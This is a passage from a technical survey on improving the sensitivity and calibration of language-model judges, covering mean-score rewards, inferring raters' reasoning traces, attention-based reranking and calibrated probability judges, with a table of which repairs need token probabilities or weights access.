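where $\hat{y}(x, z)$ is the mean score after trace $z$. Training makes high-reward traces more likely and also directly adjusts the scores that follow them.

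This raised the average correlation of a TRACT judge based on Mistral-7B from 0.632 to 0.679. Rewarding only exactly correct written scores raised it to 0.641, and rewarding written scores according to their squared error raised it to 0.634. The mean gives a more informative reward. If the reference score is 5, the other two methods give the same reward to two traces that both lead to a written 5, even if their means are 4.99 and 4.70.

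The largest judge, based on Qwen3-32B, rose from 0.626 to 0.710. It started from a judge trained on another model's traces, since the researchers didn't train a TRACT version at that size. They also didn't include a direct judge trained with squared error, the strongest rival in the TRACT experiments.

Averaging over traces hardly helps after this kind of training. The correlation for the Mistral judge went from 0.679 with one trace to 0.681 with four, and stayed there with ten. TRACT's results were also stable from one trace to five. The reward itself offers an explanation, because its expected loss splits into two parts:

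$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(\hat{y}(x,z) - y^{*})^{2}\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{z}[\hat{y}(x,z)] - y^{*}\big)^{2} + \mathrm{Var}_{z}\big(\hat{y}(x,z)\big)$$

The last term is the variance between traces, which the model can reduce only by making its traces lead to similar mean scores. Ideally, one trace then gives the score that the user would otherwise get by averaging many. Training takes a lot of compute, but each judgement afterwards needs only one trace.

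Both papers mainly measure correlation over whole test sets, which a judge can also improve by separating good responses from bad ones. Their gains are therefore only indirect evidence that the methods help a judge detect small differences.

Graded rewards have also helped a model that reasons before ranking a list of items. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) compared a reward for getting the top item right with a graded reward based on NDCG for the top five. The graded reward was better by 0.045 for an 8B model (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.077) but made no difference for a 1.7B model.

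### Inferring how human raters reached their scores

A judge can also lose sensitivity by considering the wrong things in its reasoning traces. Explanations from human raters would help, but most datasets contain only their scores. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models write 16 traces for each item and kept the first one that ended in the human rating. They then trained an 8B reasoning model on the traces they kept.

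Across eight rating tasks, including essays, stories and translations, the average rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's $\tau$) rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the ratings alone gave 0.191. The correlation rose from 0.177 to 0.463 for the complexity of short stories, but fell from 0.275 to 0.048 for how engaging they were. The comparison with ratings-only training puts direct judgement at some disadvantage, because developers had already trained this model to reason, and the researchers apparently trained the ratings-only version on all the tasks together instead of one at a time.

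A matching rating is weak evidence that a trace resembles the rater's thinking. On a five-point scale, a model that chose ratings at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human at least once in 16 tries. The paper acknowledges that a match doesn't guarantee similar reasoning, and treats the traces as useful training data whether or not they are faithful.

For models that users can't train, the researchers used the traces to rewrite the instructions for raters. They condensed common reasoning patterns into a procedure and typical criticisms at each rating level into a more detailed rubric. The new instructions raised the average correlation across four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.316 to 0.361. The models also agreed more with one another. Rewriting the instructions can make the criteria clearer, but the judge still writes a single whole number, so ties remain.

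### Taking the score from inside the model

Another option is to let the model reason but not take the score from its answer. Yan and Murawaki's reranker, Re³Rank, scores each passage using the attention from the reasoning trace's tokens to that passage. Choosing words is a discrete step, so training normally can't use a ranking error to directly adjust the part of the model that writes the trace. Yan and Murawaki use an approximation to pass the error back through this step, so they can train the trace and the scores together.

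Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, leave out the reasoning trace. Their judge, built at the company FuturixAI, has an added output layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible answer. They average these probabilities over different orders of the options and then adjust them using labelled examples. When the judge assessed solutions to mathematics problems, its probabilities differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for token probabilities from the same underlying model.

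They also used the judge as a reward to train a small model, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with a reward based on the correct answers. But the judge was overconfident on problems that the small model usually failed. It gave those answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. The comparison doesn't include a judge that reasons first, so it can't show whether reasoning would have helped on those problems.

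### Which repairs work with closed models

Many commercial services hide token probabilities, especially for reasoning models, and few let users change how a model calculates its scores. This rules out some of the repairs:

| Repair | Needs token probabilities? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the mean score | Yes | None |
| Averaging over traces | No | Several traces per item |
| Combining direct and reasoned scores | Yes, for a graded direct score | A model that can answer without reasoning |
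| Asking for a minimum level of certainty | No | Labelled examples to choose the level |
| Stated confidence | No | None |
| Grades instead of yes or no | No, but written grades tie more often | None |
| TRACT and REAL | Yes | Access to the weights, and reference scores for training |
| Rewritten rating instructions | No | Human ratings and a model with readable traces |
| Re³Rank | No | Access to the model's attention |

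Averaging over traces loses little when the probabilities are hidden, because polarised scores are almost the same as plain verdicts.
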